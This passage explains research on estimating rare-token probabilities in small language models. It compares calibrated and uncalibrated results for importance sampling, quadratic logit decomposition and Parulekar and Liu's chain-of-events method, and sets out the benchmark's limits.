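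The losses in the table also depend on a calibration step. Many raw estimates were zero, for which the loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with a·xᶜ + b. They chose the three constants separately for each method and kind of input, using the true probabilities of other target tokens. A value of c below 1 pulls the estimates together on a logarithmic scale, much as shrinkage does. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice.

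They tested the methods without calibration on the same models and kinds of input, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens, so its lead in the earlier results may be partly due to calibration. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if each of nine steps has a probability of one in ten, the whole chain has a probability of one in a billion. The method starts from a distribution fitted to the network's internal values and moves step by step toward values that would produce the target. Under a loss that penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat every other method on the one- and four-layer models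 and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

The new method still assumes independence, because its fitted distribution treats the internal values as independent once their correlations are removed. Parulekar and Liu trace some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. The benchmark is also noisy for the rarest tokens. At a probability of one in a billion, even 4.3 billion runs produce only about four hits, so the figure treated as the true probability has a standard error of about 48 per cent.

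These results all concern models with at most four layers, inputs made of independently drawn tokens, and a single output token. They don't show which approach would work better for a large model in ordinary use, where the failures that matter may involve long sequences of actions.
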